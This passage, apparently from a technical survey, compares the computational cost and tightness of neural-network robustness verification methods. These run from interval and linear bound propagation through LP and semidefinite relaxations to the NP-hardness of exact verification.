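$$S \;\le\; 1 + 2 - 0.432\,(m_1 + m_2) = 2.135, \qquad \log S \le 0.76.$$

In this case 0.76 is the exact worst-case loss.

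Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the loss from separate margins if both use the same limits l_j and u_j. Their theorem calls the fused quantity a lower bound on S, but this must be a slip, because only an upper bound on S can limit the worst-case loss. In training, the limits come from interval propagation, because computing them with backward passes would bring back the factor K. The theorem therefore compares loss fusion with interval training and does not guarantee a tighter bound than CROWN-IBP, because CROWN-IBP computes a better lower limit for each margin.

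The measured savings are close to the calculated ones. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, loss fusion cut the time per epoch from 4.7 to 2.8 times that of ordinary training, and peak memory from 20.5 GB to 10.3 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method without fusion ran out of memory on all four networks tested.

Loss fusion allowed Xu and colleagues to train on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Their network classified 16.23% of unaltered images correctly. Its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 8.73%, compared with 6.13% for an earlier network trained with interval bounds. These accuracies are far too low for practical use.

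The saving in computation applies mainly to training. A fused bound below log 2 proves robustness, because the terms e^(−m_j) then add up to less than 1 and every margin must be positive. With many classes, however, this test is too strict. If all 999 rival classes had a margin of exactly 5, the terms would add up to 6.7 and the test would fail, even though the network would be robust. Precise certification therefore requires bounding the margins separately.

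### Stopping the substitution early

Another shortcut keeps linear bounds for the hidden layers but shortens each backward pass. Full substitution takes the coefficients of every hidden neuron back to the input, even though the certifier has already found linear functions of the input for all the layers in between. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe Relaxed-CROWN-v, which goes back at most v layers and then inserts the stored functions.

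With d = n, a neuron in hidden layer m then needs at most v matrix products instead of m − 1. The one-sided cost is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{L-1} \min(m-1,\,v)\;n^3.$$

For the example network, this comes to 8n³ for v = 1, 15n³ for v = 2 and 36n³ for full substitution. Computing both sides takes twice as much computation, or about 1,780, 3,300 and 8,000 forward passes. Doubling the depth to 20 raises the sum for v = 2 from 15n³ to 35n³, and the sum for full substitution from 36n³ to 171n³. For a fixed v, the computation grows linearly with L rather than quadratically, but it still grows with the cube of the width.

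The version with v = 1, linear bound propagation (LBP), is similar to the forward mode that Xu and colleagues describe. Its main advantage on convolutional networks is that it uses less memory. Two neighbouring layers with 64 filters on a 32 × 32 image have 65,536 neurons each. A table linking every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the other has 4.3 billion entries, or 17 GB in single precision. LBP links each layer only to the 3,072 inputs, so its table takes 0.8 GB. Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network.

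The drawback, as in forward mode, is that fewer opposing effects cancel. Lyu and colleagues prove that when every unstable ReLU has a lower line of slope 0, CROWN is at least as tight as CROWN-LBP, which uses LBP for the hidden layers and one backward pass for the output. Under the same condition, CROWN-LBP is at least as tight as both LBP and CROWN-IBP, and all four methods are at least as tight as interval bounds. The theorem does not rank LBP against CROWN-IBP.

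The condition on the slope explains why CROWN, which normally uses the area rule, performed so poorly on interval-trained networks in Zhang and colleagues' earlier comparison. Lyu and colleagues tried both the area rule and slope 0 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP. The table gives the verified error at 8/255.

| Lower line | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | LBP | CROWN-LBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area rule | 70.10 | 85.66 | 100.00 | 99.99 |
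| Slope 0 | 70.10 | 70.01 | 70.05 | 69.98 |

For LBP, the average lower bound on a margin was about −246,000 with the area rule and 2.13 with slope 0. Choosing the right line takes no extra computation, yet it improved LBP by 30 points. The best linear method then beat intervals by only 0.12 points.

Lyu and colleagues attribute this small gain to inactive neurons. In the interval-trained network, most neurons output zero for every allowed input, so linear bounds and intervals gave the same result for them. In an ordinarily trained network, more than 95% of neurons were unstable, and linear bounds were several orders of magnitude tighter than intervals. The area rule usually did better than slope 0 in that network.

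Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They replaced the ReLU with a leaky version, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. After interval training, CROWN-LBP reduced the verified error from 52.02% to 47.26% at 2/255, but only from 69.05% to 68.45% at 8/255.

On an MNIST classifier, verifying one image took 0.006 seconds with intervals, 0.011 with CROWN-IBP, 0.027 with LBP and 0.25 with CROWN. These gaps are much smaller than those in the operation counts for the example network, partly because a graphics processor can perform many of the extra multiplications in parallel.

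### Estimating the bounds with random projections

Fast-Lin and the equivalent Wong–Kolter bound compute a full row of input coefficients for each hidden neuron but use only the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, Σ|a_i|. In 2018, Wong and colleagues introduced a way to estimate these sums without computing the rows.

The method relies on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If R₁, …, R_d are independent standard Cauchy numbers, then

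$$\sum_i a_i R_i \quad\text{has the same distribution as}\quad \Bigl(\sum_i |a_i|\Bigr) R_1.$$

Because the median of |R₁| is 1, a certifier can estimate Σ|a_i| at each neuron by passing r random input vectors through the network and taking the median absolute value of the r results. These passes leave out the biases and replace each ReLU with multiplication by its slope. One set of vectors works for all the neurons in a layer because Fast-Lin's upper and lower lines have the same slope.

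Computing the constants in the bounds requires similar sums over the unstable neurons of each earlier layer, so more sets of random vectors must start from those layers. For the example network, the total is about 45rn² multiply-adds. With r = 50, this is 2.25 billion, or 250 forward passes, compared with 4,000 for exact Fast-Lin bounds. The number of multiply-adds grows as rL²n², with the number of projections r replacing one factor of the width n.

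In exchange, the bounds become uncertain. The typical relative error of the median is about π/(2√r), which is 22% for r = 50 projections. Halving the error takes four times as many projections. If an estimate is too small, the resulting bound may be false. Such errors are acceptable during training but not in a proof, so the finished network needs an exact certifier.

Zhang and colleagues found that training with 50 projections took between 2 and 44 times as long as CROWN-IBP on ten small and medium-sized networks. The largest gap was on an MNIST network with three convolutional layers, which took 45 hours to train with projections and one hour with CROWN-IBP. They conclude that projections alone are not enough for larger datasets.

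They also compare CROWN-IBP's verified errors with those Wong and colleagues had published for training with projections. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the errors were nearly equal, at 46.03% for CROWN-IBP and 46.11% for projections. At 8/255, projections gave 78.22%, 11 points worse than CROWN-IBP, and on MNIST at 0.3 they gave 43.1%, compared with 7.02% for CROWN-IBP. The networks and training schedules differed, so the projections may not be the cause. Training on linear bounds generally does worse at large radii, and these results fit that pattern.

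Zhang and colleagues suggest using projections in the backward pass of CROWN-IBP as well. With ten classes this would save little, since 50 projections would replace only nine rows. It could help with hundreds of classes, but loss fusion already removes the dependence on the number of classes during training, without random error.

### Bounding part of each batch

Liu and colleagues reduce computation by computing linear bounds for only a random sample of the images in each training batch. If they bound one image in ten, a method that takes 4,000 forward passes per image takes an average of 400 per image across the batch. They still compute the ordinary loss on the whole batch and, in one version, also the loss at the points that PGD finds.

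Subsampling reduces computation by the same proportion for any network, so it does not change how computation grows with L, n or K. Each computed bound stays as tight as before, but each update reflects the certified robustness of fewer images and is therefore noisier. Liu and colleagues argue that decision boundaries near different images tend to have similar shapes, so a small sample can represent the batch. They report that subsampling worked well for their own method.

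Liu and colleagues found that subsampling greatly harmed the results of IBP and CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. Their CROWN-IBP network had a verified error of 66.28% at 2/255 with linear bounds, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 52.57% for what Liu and colleagues describe as the same architecture. Subsampling may not explain the whole difference, since Liu and colleagues also trained for only 100 epochs and Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200. Separating the two effects would require an experiment that changed only the sampling.

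Liu and colleagues add that even 52.57% is worse than their own result. But their best figures, 47.87% and 48.43%, come from an exact solver, whereas the CROWN-IBP figure comes from an incomplete certifier. With linear bounds, the same two networks have verified errors of 57.72% and 56.59%. The comparison therefore does not show that their training method produces more robust networks.

### How many passes a bound takes

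Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, state a general scaling law for incomplete verification of ReLU networks, in which computation is polynomial in the layer widths and linear in the number of bound-propagation passes. This holds for every deterministic method above, but it does not specify how much computation each pass takes or how many passes a method needs, and it does not imply that the number of passes is constant.

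The table gives the work in forward passes for the example network, with ten classes and 1,000 inputs. The figures for CROWN, Relaxed-CROWN and LBP include both upper and lower bounds.

| Method | Growth | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Ln² | 2 |
| Loss fusion with interval bounds | Ln² | 3 |
| CROWN-IBP | KLn² | 11 |
| Fast-Lin with 50 random projections | rL²n² | 250 |
| LBP | Ln²d | 1,780 |
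| Relaxed-CROWN-2 | Ln³ | 3,300 |
| CROWN | L²n³ | 8,000 |

Only intervals and loss fusion take a constant number of forward passes regardless of network size. CROWN-IBP does too if the number of classes is fixed, while CROWN takes a number roughly proportional to Ln, the depth times the width. Gokavarapu and colleagues' law holds in all these cases, because n² and n³ are both polynomials. But in a network of width 1,000, the extra factor of n is 1,000, which can determine whether a bound is practical for training.

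## Linear and semidefinite programming relaxations

CROWN uses a single line as the lower bound for each unstable ReLU, although the output is at least 0 and at least z. A certifier can keep both bounds and give the resulting problem to an optimisation solver. This gives tighter bounds, but takes far more computation than CROWN's 8,000 forward passes.

### The triangle relaxation

Together with the usual upper line, the two lower bounds enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Replacing every unstable ReLU by its triangle turns the search for the worst-case margin into a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints:

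$$\begin{aligned} \min\;\; & w\,h^{(L-1)} + b_0 \\ \text{subject to}\;\; & x' \in S, \qquad z^{(l)} = W^{(l)}h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \\ & h_i \ge 0, \quad h_i \ge z_i, \quad h_i \le \tfrac{u_i}{u_i-l_i}(z_i-l_i) \quad \text{for each unstable neuron } i. \end{aligned}$$

Here w and b₀ are the coefficients and the constant of the margin. Stable neurons need no triangle.

The program has d + 2(L − 1)n variables and (L − 1)n equations, plus three inequalities for each unstable neuron. The example network has 19,000 variables, 9,000 equations and up to 27,000 triangle inequalities, plus 2,000 limits on the inputs. The equations contain all 9 million weights below the output layer.

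The triangles depend on the intermediate bounds. These are tightest when computed by solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron beyond the first layer, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. The example network has 8,000 such neurons, so this takes 16,000 programs, plus nine for the margins. Programs for neurons in the same layer can run in parallel, but each layer's programs can start only after the previous layer's are solved.

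Interior-point solvers, a standard choice for large programs, solve a system of linear equations at each iteration. This takes on the order of n³ multiply-adds per layer, even if the solver exploits the layered structure. The 8,000 neurons have 4.5 hidden layers below them on average, so one iteration takes about as much computation as 500 forward passes. With 20 iterations per program, a rough estimate for bounding every neuron is the computation of 160 million forward passes, or 20,000 times as much as CROWN.

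### Linear bounds as solutions of the dual program

One can prove a lower bound on a linear program's optimal value without solving the program, by multiplying its inequalities by nonnegative numbers and adding them up. Solving the dual program gives the multipliers that yield the best bound.

Linear bound propagation computes one valid set of multipliers. Suppose that a neuron's output h has coefficient w in the function to be bounded. If w is positive, multiply h ≥ z by αw and h ≥ 0 by (1 − α)w, then add them:

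$$w\,h \;\ge\; \alpha\,w\,z.$$

This is the lower line with slope α, where α is the share of the multiplier that goes to the constraint h ≥ z. If w is negative, multiplying the upper constraint by |w| gives the upper line. The equations for z then carry the coefficients to the previous layer. The coefficients from a backward pass are therefore a feasible solution of the dual, as Salman, Yang and colleagues show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

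A certifier can also improve the slopes by gradient ascent, as the later method α-CROWN does. With the best slopes, the bound reaches the optimum of the linear program that uses the same intermediate bounds. In the two-input example network used for CROWN, increasing the second neuron's slope from 0 to 0.08 raises the lower bound from −42 to −40.69, the linear program's optimum.

| Method | Output range at ε = 2 |
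|---|---|
| Backward substitution, lower slope 0 | −42 to 24.29 |
| Linear program for the output only | −40.69 to 23.93 |
| Linear programs for every neuron | −36.75 to 23.93 |
| Exact | −33 to 18.86 |

Most of the improvement in the lower bound comes from tightening the intermediate bounds. Solving a linear program for the third neuron lowers its upper bound from 28 to 24.5, which shrinks its triangle.

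### The convex relaxation barrier

Solving a linear program for every neuron gives the tightest bounds possible for any method that relaxes each ReLU separately using only its own range. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that the dual of the original, nonconvex problem has the same limit.

They then measured how much the best such method would gain over fast linear bounds. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. The table shows the percentage of test images that each method failed to verify as robust, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives the range in which the true error lies.

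| Training and radius | PGD attack | Exact solver | Linear programs for every neuron | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| PGD, 0.03 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Linear bounds, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Linear bounds, 0.3 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

For the PGD-trained network at 0.1, the linear programs certify about 10 percentage points more images than linear bounds, but the share they certify is still at least 27 points below the share that is robust. No choice of slopes or intermediate bounds could close this gap while each neuron is relaxed separately.

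The barrier matters much less for networks trained on linear bounds. At a radius of 0.3, using linear programs instead of linear bounds reduces the gap to the exact answer from 7 percentage points to 0.3. Salman and colleagues give this result little weight because the absolute gain is small and the network misclassifies 39% of unaltered images. Still, it shows that training can make the triangle relaxation nearly exact for a network.

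They also tested larger networks, looking for the largest certifiable radius on ten images from each dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, PGD found adversarial examples only at radii 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the linear methods could certify. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Some of this gap may come from weak attacks.

### Relaxing neurons jointly

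The triangle relaxation ignores relationships between neurons in the same layer. Take two neurons that receive x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each neuron's value before the ReLU lies between −2 and 2, so the upper lines give

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{(x_1+x_2)+2}{2} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)+2}{2} \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The true maximum is 2, because the two neurons cannot both receive large values. A verifier that relaxes the pair jointly can add the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which the two triangles together do not imply. Singh and colleagues introduced constraints of this kind in 2019, and several later verifiers use them.

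The number of combinations makes joint relaxation difficult. A group of k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and the relaxation has to contain all of them. A layer of 1,000 unstable neurons also has 499,500 pairs and 166 million triples, so in practice a verifier can consider only a small selection of small groups. Each new constraint also makes the linear program larger.

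*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) obtains tighter bounds than the barrier allows while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It relaxes the ReLU as a function of all the neuron's inputs instead of their weighted sum alone. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) on the same inputs, the triangle gives the upper bound (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. This is the average of two other valid upper bounds, 1 + x₁ and 1 + x₂, so the smaller of the two is always at least as tight. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the triangle allows an output of 1, while 1 + x₂ gives the correct value, 0. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so the paper's algorithms add them only as needed. The paper reports that its fast propagation method outperformed the best possible method within the barrier.

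### The semidefinite relaxation

A semidefinite relaxation considers all pairs of neurons at once. It starts by writing the ReLU exactly, with one quadratic constraint:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h\,(h - z) = 0.$$

The last equation forces h to be either 0 or z. The number 1, the inputs and the outputs of all hidden neurons form one long vector v, and P = vvᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of v. Every constraint on the network is linear in P. The only difficulty left is that P must have rank 1, meaning that it comes from a single vector v. The relaxation drops this condition and requires only that P be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues).

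A matrix P that satisfies this weaker condition can be an average over several vectors, none of which has to describe a real state of the network. In the two-neuron example, P can average a vector with x = (1, 1) and h = (1.71, 0.71) and another with x = (1, −1) and h = (0.71, 1.71). Neither vector satisfies the ReLU equations, but the equations hold on average. The semidefinite bound on h₁ + h₂ is therefore 1 + √2, about 2.41, compared with 3 for the triangle relaxation and an exact maximum of 2.

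Salman and colleagues note that the triangle relaxation can give tighter bounds than the semidefinite one, for instance when each layer has only one neuron. Verifiers can add the triangle's constraints to the semidefinite program to get the benefits of both.

For the example network, v has N = 1 + d + (L − 1)n = 10,001 entries, so P has about 50 million distinct entries. A general interior-point solver treats each one as an unknown and solves a system of as many equations at every iteration, so memory grows as N⁴ and time as N⁶. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, estimate that a network with 10,000 activations would need about 10 petabytes of memory.

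*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the time complexity of semidefinite verifiers as roughly cubic. The two figures are compatible because they describe different solvers. A specialised solver can work with the constraint multipliers, which number only a few per neuron, or with a compressed form of P. Even so, Chiu and colleagues consider these methods impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

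### A solver built from forward and backward passes

Dathathri and colleagues avoid storing P altogether by working with the dual. They give each constraint a nonnegative multiplier and add the constraints to the objective, which becomes a quadratic function of v. After rescaling, every entry of v lies between −1 and 1, so the squared length of v is at most N. In its simplest form, their bound is

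$$-m_j^{*} \;\le\; c(\lambda) + \frac{N}{2}\,\max\bigl(0,\ \text{largest eigenvalue of } M(\lambda)\bigr),$$

where λ holds the multipliers, and the number c(λ) and the matrix M(λ) depend on them linearly. If the right-hand side is negative, the margin is positive. The full method adds more multipliers that make the optimisation smoother.

Each gradient step on λ requires an eigenvector of M(λ). The Lanczos algorithm approximates one by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Because M(λ) consists of the network's weights and the multipliers, the solver can compute each product without storing the matrix, using about as much computation as two forward and two backward passes. Memory therefore grows linearly with the number of activations. An iteration with k Lanczos steps takes about as much computation as 4k forward passes, regardless of the network's size.

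The number of iterations has no comparable limit. Gradient methods of this type converge if the step sizes shrink appropriately, but this doesn't determine how many steps a given network needs for a useful bound. Dathathri and colleagues also used adaptive step sizes chosen by experiment. They capped the iterations, and the longest runs on a P100 graphics processor took about 15 minutes for fully connected networks and 3 hours for convolutional ones. On a large convolutional network, a Lanczos estimate took 0.2 seconds per iteration, so three hours would allow around 54,000 iterations. With ten Lanczos steps per iteration, that would be about 2 million forward passes. The solver can stop at any time, though, because every λ gives a valid bound.

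Computing the final certificate takes more memory than the iterations. Lanczos can underestimate the largest eigenvalue, which would make the bound invalid, so the method ends by computing it exactly. This computation took five minutes on the large network. A standard exact routine stores the full matrix, so its memory grows as N² and its time as N³.

The results were much better than those from linear programs. None of the networks in the table was trained to make certification easier. The figures are percentage accuracies on 500 test images.

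| Network | Radius | Under PGD attack | Semidefinite | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,000 activations | 0.1 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 10,000 activations | 0.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 10,000 activations | 2/255 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 20,000 activations | 2/255 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between the attack and the certificate grows from 13 points on the smaller network to 31 on the larger one. Dathathri and colleagues saw the gap widen further in preliminary tests on larger networks. The solver's linear memory use lets it run on such networks, but the bounds may be too loose to be useful.

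### Interior-point vanishing

Depth can also make interior-point solvers unreliable. These solvers move through the interior of the feasible region, so they work reliably only if the problem is strictly feasible, meaning that some allowed P has only positive eigenvalues. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, found that strict feasibility tends to be lost as networks get deeper.

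The experiments used networks with 20 neurons per hidden layer and MNIST images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, with 512-bit arithmetic to rule out ordinary rounding errors. For each network, the solver searched for the feasible matrix P with the largest minimum eigenvalue. This eigenvalue was about 2 × 10⁻⁵ on average with two hidden layers, 4 × 10⁻⁹ with eight, and zero up to numerical error with ten or more. At that depth the solver finished on only 18% of the problems, and with 16 hidden layers it finished on none.

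With full-size images and ordinary precision, the original semidefinite method solved 98% of problems with eight hidden layers, 14% with ten and none with twelve. The most successful of the five remedies Ueda and colleagues tried was to delete the intermediate bounds, which the quadratic form of the ReLU does not require. This solved every problem with up to twelve hidden layers and 66% of those with sixteen.

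Their theoretical explanation is incomplete. They show that a neuron with an upper bound of zero forces a zero on the diagonal of P, which rules out strict feasibility, but their preprocessing removes all such neurons. Any inactive neuron that the preprocessing misses has a positive upper bound, so the argument does not apply to it. They also prove that a single neuron with very small weights can push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero. Deeper networks have more neurons and so more chances for this to happen, but it need not happen in every one.

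Deleting the intermediate bounds also seems to conflict with the findings of Dathathri and colleagues, who got much tighter results when they replaced interval bounds with CROWN bounds. Ueda and colleagues found little loss of tightness, but they could measure it only on problems that all the methods solved, which excludes most of the deep networks. The networks they tested also had very narrow layers. It remains unclear whether deleting the intermediate bounds would still give useful bounds on large networks.

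Ueda and colleagues expect a lack of strict feasibility to cause even more trouble for first-order solvers such as Dathathri's, but they did not test any. It could slow such a solver down or leave it with a loose bound, but it could not make the bound invalid, since any nonnegative multipliers give a valid one.

### SDP-CROWN

Chiu and colleagues use a semidefinite program to derive a better formula for linear bounds, so no solver has to run during verification. Their method, SDP-CROWN, verifies networks against attacks whose changes to the input have a limited Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 ball is much smaller than the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius, so the results below are not comparable with the earlier ones.

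CROWN handles ℓ2 attacks poorly because it computes a separate range for each neuron, which amounts to enclosing the ball in a box. The corners of a box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions are √n ρ from the centre. Suppose that the values z before a layer of ReLUs lie in a ball of radius ρ around zero, and a bound has slopes g. Propagation through the box and SDP-CROWN then give, respectively,

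$$c\cdot\text{ReLU}(z) \ge g\cdot z - \rho\sum_i |\min(g_i,0)|, \qquad c\cdot\text{ReLU}(z) \ge g\cdot z - \rho\sqrt{\sum_i \min(g_i,0)^2}.$$

The two bounds have the same slopes and differ only in the constant. The sum in the left-hand bound can be up to √n times the square root in the right-hand bound, a factor of about 32 for n = 1,000. For −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) on a disc of radius 1, both bounds have slopes of −½, and the constant improves from −1 to −0.71. This raises the lower bound on the function's minimum from −1.71 to −1.41, which is the exact value.

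If the ball has a different centre ẑ, the constant becomes

$$-\tfrac12\Bigl(\lambda(\rho^2-\lVert\hat z\rVert^2)+\tfrac1\lambda\sum_i\phi_i^2\Bigr), \qquad \phi_i=\min(c_i-g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\; g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\; 0).$$

The certifier optimises one extra parameter, λ, along with the slopes of α-CROWN. Evaluating the formula takes about n operations per layer, which is negligible compared with the matrix products.

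The largest test network had 2.47 million parameters and about 65,000 neurons, counting its inputs. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images at 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN certified 2.5% at 47 seconds per image. PGD attacks showed that at most 72.5% of the images could be robust.

However, Chiu and colleagues had trained all their networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. On the largest network, simply multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% of images in about a second. They ran a full semidefinite solver on only one network, with 200 hidden neurons, where it certified 53% of images in 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each.

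### Affine-image propagation

SDP-CROWN loses precision when a layer stretches some directions more than others. Multiplying a ball by a weight matrix usually gives a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses it in another ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual neurons, and this can be much too wide in the directions where the tilted ellipsoid is narrow. The loss of precision is harder to see in networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

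Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, keep the tilted ellipsoid, as the set of all Wx + b for x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. They also optimise the slopes g freely instead of taking them from α-CROWN. An exact treatment would need the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of the form WᵀΛW, where Λ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers. They replace it with an upper limit that needs only weighted sums along the rows:

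$$\max_i\Bigl(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{s_j}{s_i}\,|M_{ij}|\Bigr), \qquad M = W^{\top}\Lambda W.$$

The certifier tunes the positive scaling factors s to make this limit as small as possible.

Each time the multipliers change, forming M for a fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a billion multiply-adds, about as many as 111 forward passes of the example network. In a convolutional layer, two inputs interact only if a filter can cover both at once. With 4 × 4 filters on a colour image, each input interacts with at most 147 of the 3,072 inputs, including itself. The method takes advantage of this sparsity on a graphics processor.

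The table gives certified accuracy in per cent and average time per image in seconds. Only the first network was trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Under PGD attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 65,000 neurons, 8/255 | 72.5 | 2.5 (11.1) | 63.5 (38.5) | 66.5 (7.7) |
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 98 | 3 (2.3) | 42 (8.4) | 69 (10.1) |
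| MNIST, PGD training, 0.25 | 98.5 | 0 (2.5) | 33 (7.8) | 90.5 (4.4) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 75.5 | 5 (2.3) | 34.5 (7.4) | 51.5 (21.1) |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, 32/255 | 63.5 | 0.5 (2.5) | 9 (8.0) | 39.5 (24.6) |

On the last four networks, the new method took about 2 to 10 times as long as α-CROWN and certified far more images. Adding branching, which splits unstable neurons into cases, raised the share of images certified on the last network from 39.5% to 49% and doubled the time.

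These four networks are much smaller than the first, with about 4,800 hidden neurons for MNIST and 6,200 for CIFAR-10, and each has only three hidden layers. In these tests the method applied the tilted ellipsoid only to the first layer, where it is exact. Errors from earlier layers would carry over to later ones, so the advantage may shrink in deeper networks.

The 2026 results also cast doubt on the 53% from the full semidefinite solver. The later paper lists the same small MNIST network at the same radius, but its attack leaves at most 50.5% of images robust. If both papers used the same 200 images, the attack broke at least five that the solver had certified. This could be due to numerical error in the solver, or to a difference in the images or their preprocessing.

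## Exact verification and why it is hard

The relaxations described so far leave some images undecided, including some on which the network is robust. A complete certifier can settle these by splitting unstable neurons into cases, but there are strong reasons from complexity theory to think that no exact method is fast on every network. In practice, verifiers often finish after examining a tiny fraction of the cases.

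### A logical formula as a network

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The search for an adversarial example qualifies, because one forward pass shows whether a candidate works. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all of NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

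Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that this holds even for simple constraints on the input and output. One way to see why is to turn a logical formula into a network. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

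Let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For each clause, add up its three terms, counting "not c" as 1 − c, so that the example gives s = a + b + (1 − c). A ReLU then computes max(0, 1 − s), which is 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if at least one is true. Inputs between 0 and 1 have no logical meaning, so the network also penalises each input by its distance t from the nearer of 0 and 1. ReLUs can compute this distance too, and the margin is

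$$m(x) = \sum_{\text{clauses}} \max(0,\,1-s) + \sum_i t(x_i) - \tfrac12, \qquad t(x_i) = x_i - \max(0,\,2x_i-1).$$

If some assignment satisfies the formula, both sums are zero there and the margin is −½. If no assignment does, the margin is at least ½ everywhere. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 leaves at least one clause false, with s = 0. Undoing the rounding raises that clause's s by at most the total distance its three inputs move, and the second sum includes those distances. The two sums therefore add up to at least 1.

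The inputs fill an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every coordinate is ½. The network is robust on this ball exactly when the 3-SAT formula has no solution, so a complete certifier that always finished in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network needs only one hidden layer of at most c + 2v neurons.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks of this size, inspired by the constructions of Katz and colleagues. The networks keep the formula and the penalty as separate outputs.

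### Approximate answers

Estimating the worst-case margin is no easier in general. For the network above, any estimate with an error below ½ would reveal whether the formula has a solution. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

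The size of the smallest damaging perturbation is also hard to approximate. In their 2018 paper on Fast-Lin, Weng and colleagues measured a perturbation by the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs (the ℓ1 norm). They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate this size to within a factor of 0.99 times the natural logarithm of the number of neurons. For 9,000 neurons, this factor is about nine.

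An attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest damaging perturbation, and a certifier gives a lower bound. The theorem implies that a polynomial-time attack and a polynomial-time certifier cannot always give bounds within that factor of each other, because together they would be the algorithm it rules out. The theorem does not directly cover the ℓ∞ ball, and on many networks the two bounds are much closer than that factor.

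### Networks with few inputs

Image classifiers have thousands of inputs, but some networks that control machines have only five. Exact verification might be easy for networks with so few inputs, no matter how wide they are.

Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat surface in the d-dimensional input space. Together, n such surfaces cut the space into O(nᵈ) regions. Within one region, the values entering the second hidden layer are linear in the input, so that layer's neurons cut the region into O(nᵈ) smaller ones. After all L − 1 hidden layers, there are

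$$O\bigl(n^{(L-1)d}\bigr)$$

regions, and the network is linear on each. Froese and colleagues prove that an algorithm can list these regions and solve a linear program on each in about n^((L−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

For a network with two layers of weights, 1,000 hidden neurons and 10 inputs, the formula gives 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ regions. The actual maximum is lower, about 2.7 × 10²³, because big-O notation omits a divisor of 10!, or about 3.6 million. A machine that processed a billion regions per second would still need about eight million years to get through them. Adding a second hidden layer would raise the formula's figure to 10⁶⁰.

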